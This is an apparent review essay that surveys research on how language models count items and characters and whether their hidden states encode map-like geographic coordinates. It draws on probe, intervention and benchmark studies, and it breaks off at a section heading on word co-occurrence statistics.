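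To test the theory, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to report how often each token occurred in a sequence. Errors grew as the vocabulary became larger than the hidden state, until the models did no better than a program that always guessed the average. More layers and attention heads delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones.

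The theory says much less about large models. The most general theorem in the paper, which covers any number of layers, states that some list of *N* + 1 tokens will produce an error of at least

*N*/2 − *C* / (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1),

where *m* is the size of the vocabulary, *d* is the length of the hidden state, and *C* grows with the size of the weights and the number of layers. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the subtracted term is about 328 × *C*. Even if *C* were only 1, the theorem would allow perfect counting of any list shorter than about 650 items. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that transformers can in principle detect quite complicated relations between counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds the product of two others. Whether training leads a model to such a solution is a separate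 question.

Yehudai and colleagues tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion weights, requiring each to answer immediately with a number. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences got longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had more code, mathematics or logic in their training, made far smaller errors, though these also grew with length. The paper attributes the remaining errors to the transformer architecture, but all four models are transformers, so the large differences between them must have other causes, of which training is the most obvious.

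Chang and Bisk trained small transformers to output a running count after each item. Some also learned to recite numbers well past the length of the longest list they counted in training. These models recited the numbers perfectly but got every count beyond that length wrong. Similarly, a child may be able to say the number words up to ten but not hand over four sweets.

The models did better when each training list started from an arbitrary number, such as 30, and they had to continue with 31 and 32. With this training, a four-layer transformer using one common method of encoding positions got 99% of the larger counts right in the best of five runs. Four-layer models using the other methods got between 46% and 84%. Older recurrent networks, which update a single running state after each item, succeeded at every task. Recurrent networks can therefore extend a count much more easily than transformers,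 which tend to learn the totals they have practised. A language model that counts correctly up to 50 may have learned each total separately, since ordinary text contains many lists of these lengths.

### Letters inside tokens and characters in a line

If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", a model can find the three r's only if it knows that "straw" contains one and "berry" two. It can learn such facts from text that spells words out, but a wrong answer may then come from faulty spelling instead of faulty counting. To check, one can put spaces between the letters so that each becomes a separate token. If the model now answers correctly, it can count the letters, and its earlier error came from not having them individually.

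Spelling does not seem to be the only problem. In a study of letter counting, Ayan Datta and others found that Llama and Qwen models encode the correct count in early layers and suppress it in later ones, according to *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026).

Although a model's input doesn't show the letters in each token, the model can learn how long each token is. Many old emails, court rulings and code files have a maximum line width. Predicting where a line ends in such a text requires the number of characters already in the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding the word "aluminum" would take a space and eight letters, one character more than will fit, so the next token should be a line break.

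Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

Ten features inside the model each respond to a different range of character counts in the current line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Together the features trace a curve through the hidden states, with nearby counts close together. The model has a similar curve for the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset, which makes them respond when a particular number of characters remains.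 Combining several heads with different offsets gives a more precise estimate of the number remaining.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this curve, which lies almost entirely within six directions of the hidden state. Erasing those directions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. In a line with 42 characters, they also replaced the part of the hidden state that represents 42 with the average for other counts. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six directions.

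This is good evidence that the model uses an internal quantity. That quantity probably comes from pretraining, because predicting line breaks is part of predicting text, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even a Pythia model with 70 million weights learns to do it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned the same task. Erasing the directions for the character count had no effect early in training, but began to have one as the curve formed and the model started to predict line breaks accurately.

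However, Claude adds up the lengths of tokens and has no tag for each character, so it is not counting characters by Gelman and Gallistel's principles. The representation is also approximate, since probes trained after the first layer were typically off by about five characters. Claude is measuring a length, which is what the task requires, but the same method would not be accurate enough to tell a list of 11 items from a list of 12.

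### Counts that do not reach the answer

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven chat-trained models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The lists contained common words, rare words, words in other languages or random strings of consonants and digits. The table shows each model's accuracy on two kinds of list and its typical mistakes, with all figures in per cent. The last column shows how often a linear probe on the last layer recovered the true count when the model answered wrongly, measured on a separate set of 520 lists of common words.

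| Model | Right, common words | Right, random strings | Typical mistake | True count decodable when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58 | 77 | A nearby even number | 89 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70 | 92 | A nearby even number | 85 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86 | 93 | Too high | 86 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45 | 70 | A nearby even number | 93 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38 | 46 | A nearby even number | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | 45 | One of a few middling numbers | 95 |
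| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 54 | Too low | 96 |

The random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet every model counted them more accurately. Splitting items into more tokens doesn't explain these mistakes, though it may explain mistakes with letters. The random strings were easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Qwen 32B is strongly biased toward even numbers when it counts. In one test with 20 lists of each length, it counted every list of 10 items correctly but only one list of 11. An estimator would not be so much better at 10 than at 11. When Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the first digit of the answer for a list of 11, the model gave "2" a probability of 89% as the next digit and "1" only 11%. The bias persisted across several rewordings of the question, including one in which the model had to state how many arguments it would pass to a software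 tool.

Some of this bias was present before chat training. The base version of Qwen 32B was 47 percentage points more accurate on common-word lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Chat training widened this gap to 77 points, and widened Qwen 14B's from 22 points to 53. When OLMo's base version was wrong, it tended to answer with a small number such as 5, whereas its chat version's wrong answers tended to be larger. A chat model's mistakes are therefore an unreliable guide to what pretraining alone produced.

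The probe results suggest that the models encode the right count but fail to output it. On questions the models answered wrongly, a probe trained to predict the right count was correct 85% to 96% of the time, while a probe trained to predict the model's answer was correct only 40% to 76% of the time. A probe trained with shuffled labels was correct only about 7% of the time, so memorisation cannot explain the 85% to 96% scores.

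The probes did not extrapolate. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items, its average prediction was about 10 for every longer length, and it never got a longer list exactly right. But when they left only one length between 11 and 14 out of the training data, the probe got more than 70% of the lists of that length right. Both results make sense if the model represents counts along a curve, as Claude does for characters. A linear probe fitted to one stretch of a curve will go wrong where the curve bends, even if the next stretch is just as orderly. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks information about longer lists.

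Venkatesh tested five small chat models on lists such as "apple apple apple" to find the point at which the answer goes wrong. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8", Llama-3.2-3B answered "14", and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Adding commas between the words corrected the answers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not that of Llama-3.2-1B.

To see how an answer develops, Venkatesh applied the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows the number each layer would produce if it were the last. In the three failing models, the wrong answer became fixed about 85% to 93% of the way through the network, and a feed-forward step produced it. Linear probes still recovered the correct count from the same layers with almost perfect accuracy.

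The paper describes this as a late step overwriting a correct count, but its experiments only partly support that. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number just before this step was "12" for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the step was replacing one fixed guess with another. Removing it never corrected a wrong answer, and for lists of 12 and 15 apples it changed the answer from 8 to 16. The results for Llama-3.2-3B support the explanation better. Venkatesh replaced the late step's output with its average from lists of different words, and for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. The late step clearly contributes to the mistake, but without its influence the estimate is still often off by one.

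A probe can also read a count that doesn't affect the answer, because the output step scores each number by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector for that number. Suppose the first entry of a two-number hidden state holds the count, and the output vectors are (0, 2) for "9" and (0, 3) for "10". The hidden states (9, 1) and (10, 1) both give scores of 2 and 3, so the model answers "10" in both cases, although a probe could read the count perfectly. According to a summary by Ait Hou and colleagues, Gabriel Garcia's *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) attributes counting failures to a mismatch of this kind.

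Other experiments fit this explanation. Dai and Fan shifted the final token's hidden state along the direction a probe used to read the count, but the answers of six open models almost never changed. Replacing the whole hidden state in the last layer did change the answers. This effect came from the part of the state aligned with the output vectors for numbers, which the models also used when they only copied a number from the prompt.

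If the mistakes had a common cause, a repair for one model should work for others. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late feed-forward step. This corrected 20% to 25% of the mistakes on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only about 6% in Gemma 27B, which makes similar mistakes. Across a wider set of lists, the change corrected 84 of Qwen 32B's wrong answers and made 182 correct answers wrong.

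### Whether the probes read the count or the length

Venkatesh's prompts differed only in the number of repeated words, and each word was one token, so a prompt with ten apples was exactly one token longer than a prompt with nine. A probe could therefore recover the count from the prompt's length, which a model may well represent for reasons other than counting. The probe for repeated words also used only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. With so few prompts and so many numbers in each hidden state, any smooth change with length would be enough for a high score, even on a prompt the probe wasn't trained on.

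The main probe test by Ait Hou and colleagues has a similar weakness. Common words usually take one token each, so the count tends to rise with the length in tokens. Shuffling the labels cannot reveal this problem, because it breaks their link with length as well as with the count.

The models' answers show that they aren't simply reporting length. If they were, they should have given much higher numbers for the random strings, which took four times as many tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues also gave Qwen 32B lists in which some items had several words. When a list had an even number of items, the model answered with the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and with the number of words at most 12.5% of the time. However, these results are about the models' answers, so they don't establish what the probes read when a model answers wrongly.

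Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing a target symbol with other symbols. For example, "a b b a b" has a length of 5 and contains two a's. They varied the length and the count independently and trained a probe for each. In all six models, the directions for length and count were different, and in most cases they were nearly at right angles. The probes for the count had an R² of 0.70 to 0.99, so the models represent something about the count that is separate from the length.

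But the count was much less exact than the earlier studies suggest. After rounding, the probes gave the right count only 19% to 29% of the time, though 43% to 86% of their predictions were within one. The models answered exactly right 10% to 48% of the time. The probe was more accurate than the model in three of the six models, by 3, 9 and 16 percentage points, and less accurate in the other three. A probe trained on rows of identical symbols failed on the mixed sequences. It may have learned to detect length instead of count, or the models may represent the count differently in the two tasks. In either case, the figures of 85% to 96% probably overstate how often a model represents the exact count but doesn't output it.

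Dai and Fan also provide the best evidence that models use a running count. They took a row of identical symbols and replaced the hidden states of its last eight to twelve items with those from a longer or shorter row. They then added more symbols and asked for the total. Suppose the original row has 20 items, the other row has 30, and 5 are added. A model that relies on the replaced states should answer 35, while one that counts the symbols in the text should answer 25.

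OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the answer predicted from the replaced states in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. The answer did not change when the replacement states came from a row with the same count at a different place in the prompt, so the states carried more than a position in the prompt. In a row of identical items, an item's place within the row is the same as the running count, which the task requires the model to track.

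This running count works only up to a limit. Dai and Fan lengthened the rows until each model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch a tenth as long as the limit. Pure estimation would produce a more gradual decline, so below the limit many models seem to do something more exact. Some errors above the limit are also too regular for estimation. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors there, 32 were exactly 100 too low.

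The limit also depends on the symbols. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). According to Gelman and Gallistel, it should not matter what one counts. The change would hardly affect a person counting with a pencil. So even where the models' counting is exact, it is much narrower than ordinary counting.

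### Counting in written steps

A model that writes "7: kiwi" in a numbered list no longer has to compute the total in one pass. To continue, it only needs the next item, which is in the text, and the number after 7, which follows a very common pattern. A finished list fits Gelman and Gallistel's definition of counting because each item gets one number, the numbers are in order and the last one is the total. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked models to list the items before answering, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B got 97% to 100% right, and the preference for even numbers disappeared.

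In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records about cities through long passages and asked models to count them. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of 12 models or pairs of models answering immediately was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Reasoning before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

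Without reasoning, some attention heads attended to all the records at once when the model was about to answer. Switching off these heads changed Qwen3-8B's answers by 55% on average, compared with 4% for other heads in the same layers. With reasoning, heads attended to one record at a time. A simple classifier given Qwen3-8B's hidden state was right 98% of the time about how many records the model had reached, compared with 46% without reasoning. Counting in separate steps avoids much of the blurring that comes from averaging over the records.

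Written steps introduce a different source of error, because the model can skip an item or list it twice. If it mishandles each item with probability γ, independently of the others, its chance of counting *N* items correctly is about (1 − γ)^*N*. For 20 items, that chance is 82% with an error rate of 1%, but only 36% with an error rate of 5%. Shan and colleagues found that accuracy did fall when large counts and long passages were combined.

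The method also requires the model to find its place again after each step, which is hard in a row of identical symbols. This may be why Dai and Fan found that reasoning typically did not help. Across 77 models that they tested with and without reasoning, the median change in the limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when reasoning. Some models improved, and either gpt-oss-120b or its smaller version roughly doubled its limit. Gemma 4 26B lost 40% of its limit because it often kept recounting after reaching a first total, until it ran out of tokens. In an experiment by Yehudai and colleagues, Gemma 2 added items that were not in the sequence or made up the output of a computer program.

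A model that counts by writing a numbered list still has to give each object one tag and stop at the right place, as does a child who counts aloud or an adult who makes tally marks. We do not usually say that the voice or the marks did the counting, which is a reason to doubt the objection that the list keeps the total and the model merely copies items and recites numbers. Some of the tracking also seems to remain inside the model. Shan and colleagues report that models keep and update an internal counter even when the items they write have no numbers, and their interventions suggest that this counter guides the next step and the final answer.

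The objection is stronger when a model writes a line of code that returns the length of a list. The computer then counts the items, and the model only needs to know that this is the right program to run. A model that could not count at all could do this equally well.

Written counting can therefore be genuine, but a high score with written steps does not show whether the model could find the total in a single pass, or how much of its ability comes from pretraining. Ordinary text contains many numbered lists, so a base model has probably learned how to continue one, while chat and reasoning training may have taught it when to start one. Ait Hou and colleagues tested listing only on chat-trained models. A more direct test of what a model learns from predicting text would be to give a base model a list of items and the first two lines of a numbered copy.

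## Maps, places and distances

Unlike counting a list, answering a question about places draws on geographical knowledge from training, which a model could store as a map or as a list of regions. Suppose a program stores only which country each city is in and where the middle of each country is. It would put Brest and Strasbourg at the same point in central France, although Brest is near the Atlantic coast and Strasbourg is about 900 kilometres away on the German border. The program would do well on most questions about cities in distant countries. But it could not determine which of the two is further east, and it would place Strasbourg closer to Brest than to Stuttgart, which is only about 110 kilometres from Strasbourg.

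A model with an internal map could put places in the right order within a region and work out distances that no text states. If its hidden states change steadily with position, a probe trained on some parts of the world should also work in others. The probe could not place a country missing from its training data if the model had only a list of places.

### Coordinates in hidden states

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 3,527 cities from the hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for sentences such as "He lives in Rome". The average error was 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is often small enough to find the right continent but not the right country.

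They also trained probes on shuffled coordinates and calculated how much smaller the error was with the true ones:

error reduction = 1 − (error with true coordinates / error with shuffled coordinates).

With a linear probe, the reduction for cities was 0.56 for BERT-large and 0.50 for Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec did better, at 0.67 compared with 0.59 for BERT-large. The language models had no clear advantage over static vectors, so Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encoded only limited geographic information. But the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, which suggested that models could learn more geography from text than these had.

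Gurnee and Tegmark tested much larger models on 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. Linear probes that predicted each place's coordinates from the hidden states of its name reached an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2 and 0.91 for the 70-billion-weight version. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate. The linear probes also mostly worked on kinds of places left out of their training, such as natural landmarks, so the models seem to encode the locations of cities and landmarks along the same directions.

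Gurnee and Tegmark argue that these results favour coherent representations of the world over "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They claim that Llama-2 has basic ingredients of a world model, but not a complete one, which would also represent how one event causes another. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, had little doubt about the results but replied that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". His reply does not settle whether the correlation comes from a map, a list of countries, or something simpler.

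### What static vectors and spelling can predict

Barenholtz ran the same analysis on static vectors. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the set of vectors. This method gives London in England and London in Ontario the same vector, so Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, learned from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares these article vectors with two language models on the same 5,984 places.

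| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
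| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², but Pythia places a typical city or lake much more accurately, with a median error half as large. R² does not show this difference because it depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors count heavily. For example, a probe that misses three places by 500 kilometres and a fourth by 5,000 has about the same total squared error as one that misses all four by 2,540.

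Llama-2 has a clear advantage on both measures. An error of 758 kilometres is slightly more than the distance from Paris to Marseille, while one of 2,448 kilometres is almost the distance from Paris to Moscow. Averaging the unprocessed vectors that the model looks up for a name's tokens gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so most of this advantage comes from Llama-2's layers.

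However, a predictor given only each place's country does even better. Barenholtz assigned every place the average coordinates of the training places in its country and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Nearly all the variation in the coordinates is between countries, so a probe can reach an R² of 0.9 with almost no information about positions within them.

Barenholtz measured order within countries by subtracting each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlating the remainders. The list of countries scores zero on this measure. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on a slightly larger set of places than the one in the table. These correlations are reliably higher than those of the static word vectors, but they are low. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country,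 R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the probe's distinctions within countries added more error than they removed.

This is partly due to the probe. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error, and separating Brazil from Japan reduces that error far more than ordering the cities of France. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. R² fell to almost zero, as it must when the probe has no information about countries, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict about positions within countries. Llama-2's hidden states therefore contain considerably more information about these positions than the original probe used, and the word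 associations in static vectors account for only part of that information.

Even a correlation of 0.55 does not require a map, because a model could produce it from a finer list of which region each place is in. Large countries such as the United States carry the most weight in the correlation because their places are the most widely scattered. A model that stored only which state each American town is in would order those towns fairly well. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such regions could explain their results.

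A place name's spelling also gives clues to its location. Garg predicted the coordinates of the same places from runs of two to four characters in their names, without a language model, and got an R² of 0.61. Many names contain fragments typical of a local language, and some, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", include a state. The Llama-2 probes closed 70% to 77% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so at world scale they reflect much more than spelling.

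The results are different for New York City, where Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places such as schools and bridges reached an R² of 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark took the improvement as a sign that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. But Garg got 0.33 from spelling alone, with an uncertainty range of 0.29 to 0.37. Place names in the city often contain a borough or a street number, and the larger model may just have made better use of these details.

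These comparisons show that a high R² is not enough to establish that a model has a map, but they do not show that it lacks one. Barenholtz does not claim that they do, and describes several limits of the comparison. Each article vector is already matched to the right place, while Llama-2 has to work out which place a name refers to. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, which was the source of the places. The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion weights, so larger models may represent positions within countries better.

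### Countries and continents missing from the probe's training

Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and used the same error measure as for years of death, on which random predictions score 50%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 7.1% when the training data included every country and 16.4% for countries that were left out. The probe tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

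Word associations could produce some of this result. Text about Belgium has much in common with text about France and the Netherlands, so a probe trained on those two countries might put Belgian towns near them even if the model had no coordinates. Barenholtz did not repeat this test with static vectors. For the boroughs of New York, leaving one out raised the figure for the largest model from 26.2% to 43.3%, which is not far from random.

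Barenholtz instead left whole continents out of the probes' training data, and the probes failed to locate places on those continents from any of the representations. For Llama-2, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average position for every place. A probe trained without the Americas typically misplaced American locations by about 150 degrees of longitude.

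This test is very demanding because nearly all the places outside the Americas lie between about 20 degrees west and 180 degrees east, so the probe had to extrapolate to longitudes it had no examples of. Latitude and longitude are also awkward targets because the Earth is round. Suva in Fiji is at 178 degrees east and Apia in Samoa is at 172 degrees west, so their longitudes are 10 degrees apart on the globe but 350 degrees apart on a flat map.

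In a forum post, jacob_drori, in *there is a globe in your llm*, proposed training probes to predict three coordinates instead of two. For latitude φ and longitude λ, a point on a globe of radius 1 has the coordinates

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ.

According to the post, a globe is more useful than an atlas for working out distances. If two places are represented as unit vectors from the globe's center, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and multiplying that angle in radians by the Earth's radius gives the distance.

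If a model stores positions on a globe, longitude is a curved function of its hidden states, so a linear probe trained on one side of the world would go wrong on the other. Linear probes for the length of a list failed in a similar way on lists longer than those in their training. The failure on continents shows that no single pair of directions gives latitude and longitude everywhere. If probes for the three-dimensional coordinates x, y and z failed in the same way, that would be stronger evidence against a map.

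*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trained language models to describe locations in two cities, then tested them on parts of the cities left out of training. It reports that models given coordinates as text recalled the training locations well, but those given a continuous code for location described the missing parts better. Written coordinates are strings of tokens, and the tokens themselves do not indicate that 48.86 is close to 48.87. Since these abilities came from additional training, they do not show what the models had learned in pretraining.

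### Reno and San Diego

People also use regions to judge where places are. Reno is more than two degrees of longitude west of San Diego, but in 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to think San Diego is further west. People seem to reason that it must be, because San Diego is in California, Reno is in Nevada, and California is west of Nevada.

*Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for the direction from one city to another, including misleading pairs in which that direction differs from the direction between the cities' states or countries. GPT-4 got 32.9% of the misleading pairs right, GPT-3.5 15.7% and Llama-2 7.1%. All three scored above 85% on the other pairs.

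We would expect this pattern from a model that answers from a list of regions. The kind of direction in the questions does not explain it. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025), models are less accurate with directions such as northeast than with north or east, but both groups of questions in the test asked for directions such as northeast. However, the test has only 14 questions, and all three models are now old.

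The models may still have finer information than this mistake suggests. People who misplace Reno may know that the Californian coast runs southeast but not use this knowledge when they answer. Llama-2's hidden states contain some information about positions within countries, so its answers may also leave out something it represents. But making the same mistake as people is no evidence that the models have a map like people's, since the program with a list of countries would make it too.

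### Distances between cities

A model can correctly answer that Berlin is nearer to Paris than Rome is by knowing only which country each city is in and roughly where those countries are, because the middle of Germany is closer to the middle of France than the middle of Italy is. A better question is whether Strasbourg is nearer to Stuttgart or to Brest. Stuttgart is nearer, but a model relying on countries would choose Brest because it is also in France. Another test is to ask for many distances and check whether they are consistent. If a model gives 300 kilometres from A to B, 400 from B to C and 900 from A to C, no map can place all three cities at those distances, because the route from A to C through B is only 700 kilometres.

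In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) used a language model's distance estimates to locate 93 American cities, which form 4,278 pairs. They had LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is". They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. Finally, they rotated, scaled and shifted the arrangement to fit the known positions of 92 cities and read off the position of the remaining one.

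The average error was 347 kilometres, compared with 1,440 kilometres for random guesses. Even with the true distances, the same method was off by 190 kilometres, partly because a flat arrangement cannot reproduce a curved surface exactly. The model's distances had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones.

Bhandari and colleagues also estimated how close two cities are from how often they appear in the same sentence in a large sample of web text. This gave an error of 1,237 kilometres, hardly better than guessing, so LLaMA's distances did not come simply from how often the two names occur together. The scaling method began its search from the true positions of the 92 known cities, but that start cannot have been enough to place the remaining city, because the method would then have worked with the sentence counts too.

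However, correct distances are consistent with each other whatever their source. Many websites and road atlases list distances between American cities, so a model could pass this test by recalling many of them. Bhandari and colleagues counted how often cities appear together but not how often a text states the distance between them. Testing pairs of small towns would be more informative, since text is much less likely to state the distance between them.

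LLaMA's answers depended to some extent on the wording. After "Albany, New York is near", the model tended to name closer cities than after "Albany, New York and". Across all the cities, the rank correlation between distance and how often the model named a city was −0.33 with "near" and −0.12 with "and". How often the cities appear together in text correlated about equally with the model's choices in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. With "far from", the named cities were generally further away, but the correlation with distance was close to zero.

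Bhandari and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B for the coordinates of 3,527 cities around the world, and its accuracy depended on which cities it answered for. With one phrasing, the model gave coordinates for 31% of the cities, with an average error of 386 kilometres. After three worked examples, it gave coordinates for 99%, and the average error rose to 1,634 kilometres. Without the examples, the model had probably answered mainly for the cities it could locate most accurately.

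Newer models can be far more precise about well-known places. In a test reported in *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), GPT-4o gave the coordinates of a landmark with a typical error of 268 metres. But a model can learn a landmark's coordinates as an isolated fact, like a telephone number.

In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 17 tasks with coordinates and place names. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% (an average error of about 0.1%) at calculating the distance between two points from their coordinates, which requires the formula for distance on a sphere but no knowledge of places. Another task, naming the city at given coordinates, depends on knowledge of places instead. The best model at this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named only 23% of cities correctly.

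When the models failed to name the city, they often gave a more prominent one in the right country or region. Accuracy also varied by region, and perhaps with how much people write about a place in English. On average, the models correctly named 14.7% of North American cities but 2.6% of South Asian ones. A map can be used to find coordinates from names and names from coordinates, but these results suggest that the models identify countries well and individual cities much less reliably.

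Truong and colleagues found that small changes to the coordinates had little effect on the answers, and took this as a sign of genuine understanding rather than memorisation. The result is evidence against models recalling exact strings of digits. But a model that only associated ranges of coordinates with countries would be just as robust, because a small change rarely moves a point across a border.

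GPSBench also includes questions about which of four cities is closest to another. In the paper's example, the four options are on different continents, so knowing roughly where each city is would usually be enough. Such questions can show that a model has a rough knowledge of world geography, but not that it could identify Strasbourg as closer to Stuttgart than to Brest.

### Whether changing the coordinates changes the answer

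Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained a probe to read a city's coordinates from the twelfth layer of GPT-Neo, a next-word model with 1.3 billion weights. They then changed the city's hidden state in 80 small steps, to move the probe's prediction either closer to the correct coordinates or further away. With the state changed, they had the model complete a sentence about which country the city is in.

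Moving the hidden states away from the correct coordinates lowered the model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, so the model had originally named the wrong country for about half the cities. Moving them towards the correct coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible performance, but its original error rate left plenty of room to improve. If wrong coordinates had been causing many of these mistakes, correcting them should have helped more.

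The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. The probe's error can grow without limit, so eighty steps that increase it may produce hidden states unlike any that occur in normal use, and the model could fail for that reason alone. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name the country from the last layer, and random changes had no effect on it. They don't report testing random changes on the model's own completions.

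They also moved Tokyo's hidden state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. This is better evidence than the loss of accuracy, because the scores moved in the direction expected from the new coordinates. But the scores would also change this way if the probe's directions separated South America from Asia without representing anything finer, and naming a country does not require coordinates. If GPT-Neo used a map, moving Strasbourg's hidden state westwards within France should make the model more likely to call Strasbourg close to Brest, while its country stayed the same.

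*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses this experiment as an example of how to test whether a model uses the match between its hidden states and the real layout of the world. It notes that the models were not trained on human feedback. Any spatial information GPT-Neo used to complete the sentences therefore came from learning to predict text.

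Work on distance itself is at an early stage. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) swapped internal values between prompts about being "near" a place and prompts about being some number of "miles from" it. The swaps had a much stronger effect when the distance reached hundreds of miles. For the words "miles from", the effect was weak and spread over many parts of the network, so these preliminary results do not identify a step that calculates or compares distances.

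Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama-2 whose activity tracks the location of a place, and switched off two of them, one at a time, while the 7-billion-parameter model processed Wikipedia articles. Without the first neuron, the predictions that worsened most were mainly about climate. In one sentence about a town with a tropical savanna climate, the correct climate code became about eight times less probable (its loss rose by 2.1). Without the second, many of the worst-affected predictions were of the word "Europe", as in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. These are the most extreme cases from a large body of text, but they show that the model uses information about location in ordinary prediction. A rough latitude is often enough to predict a tropical climate, and knowing the continent is enough to predict "Europe", so neither neuron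 needs to carry the more precise positions required to compare distances within a country.

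## How word statistics alone can produce a number line or a map

Models like Llama-2 are pretrained only on text, so whatever they encode about the positions of places must come from it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how this could happen. Their theory starts from how often words occur near each other, which is the only information that static word vectors use. If that rate depends only on how far apart two words' meanings are in time or space, the vectors must form circles, curved lines or maps.

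### A table of which words occur together

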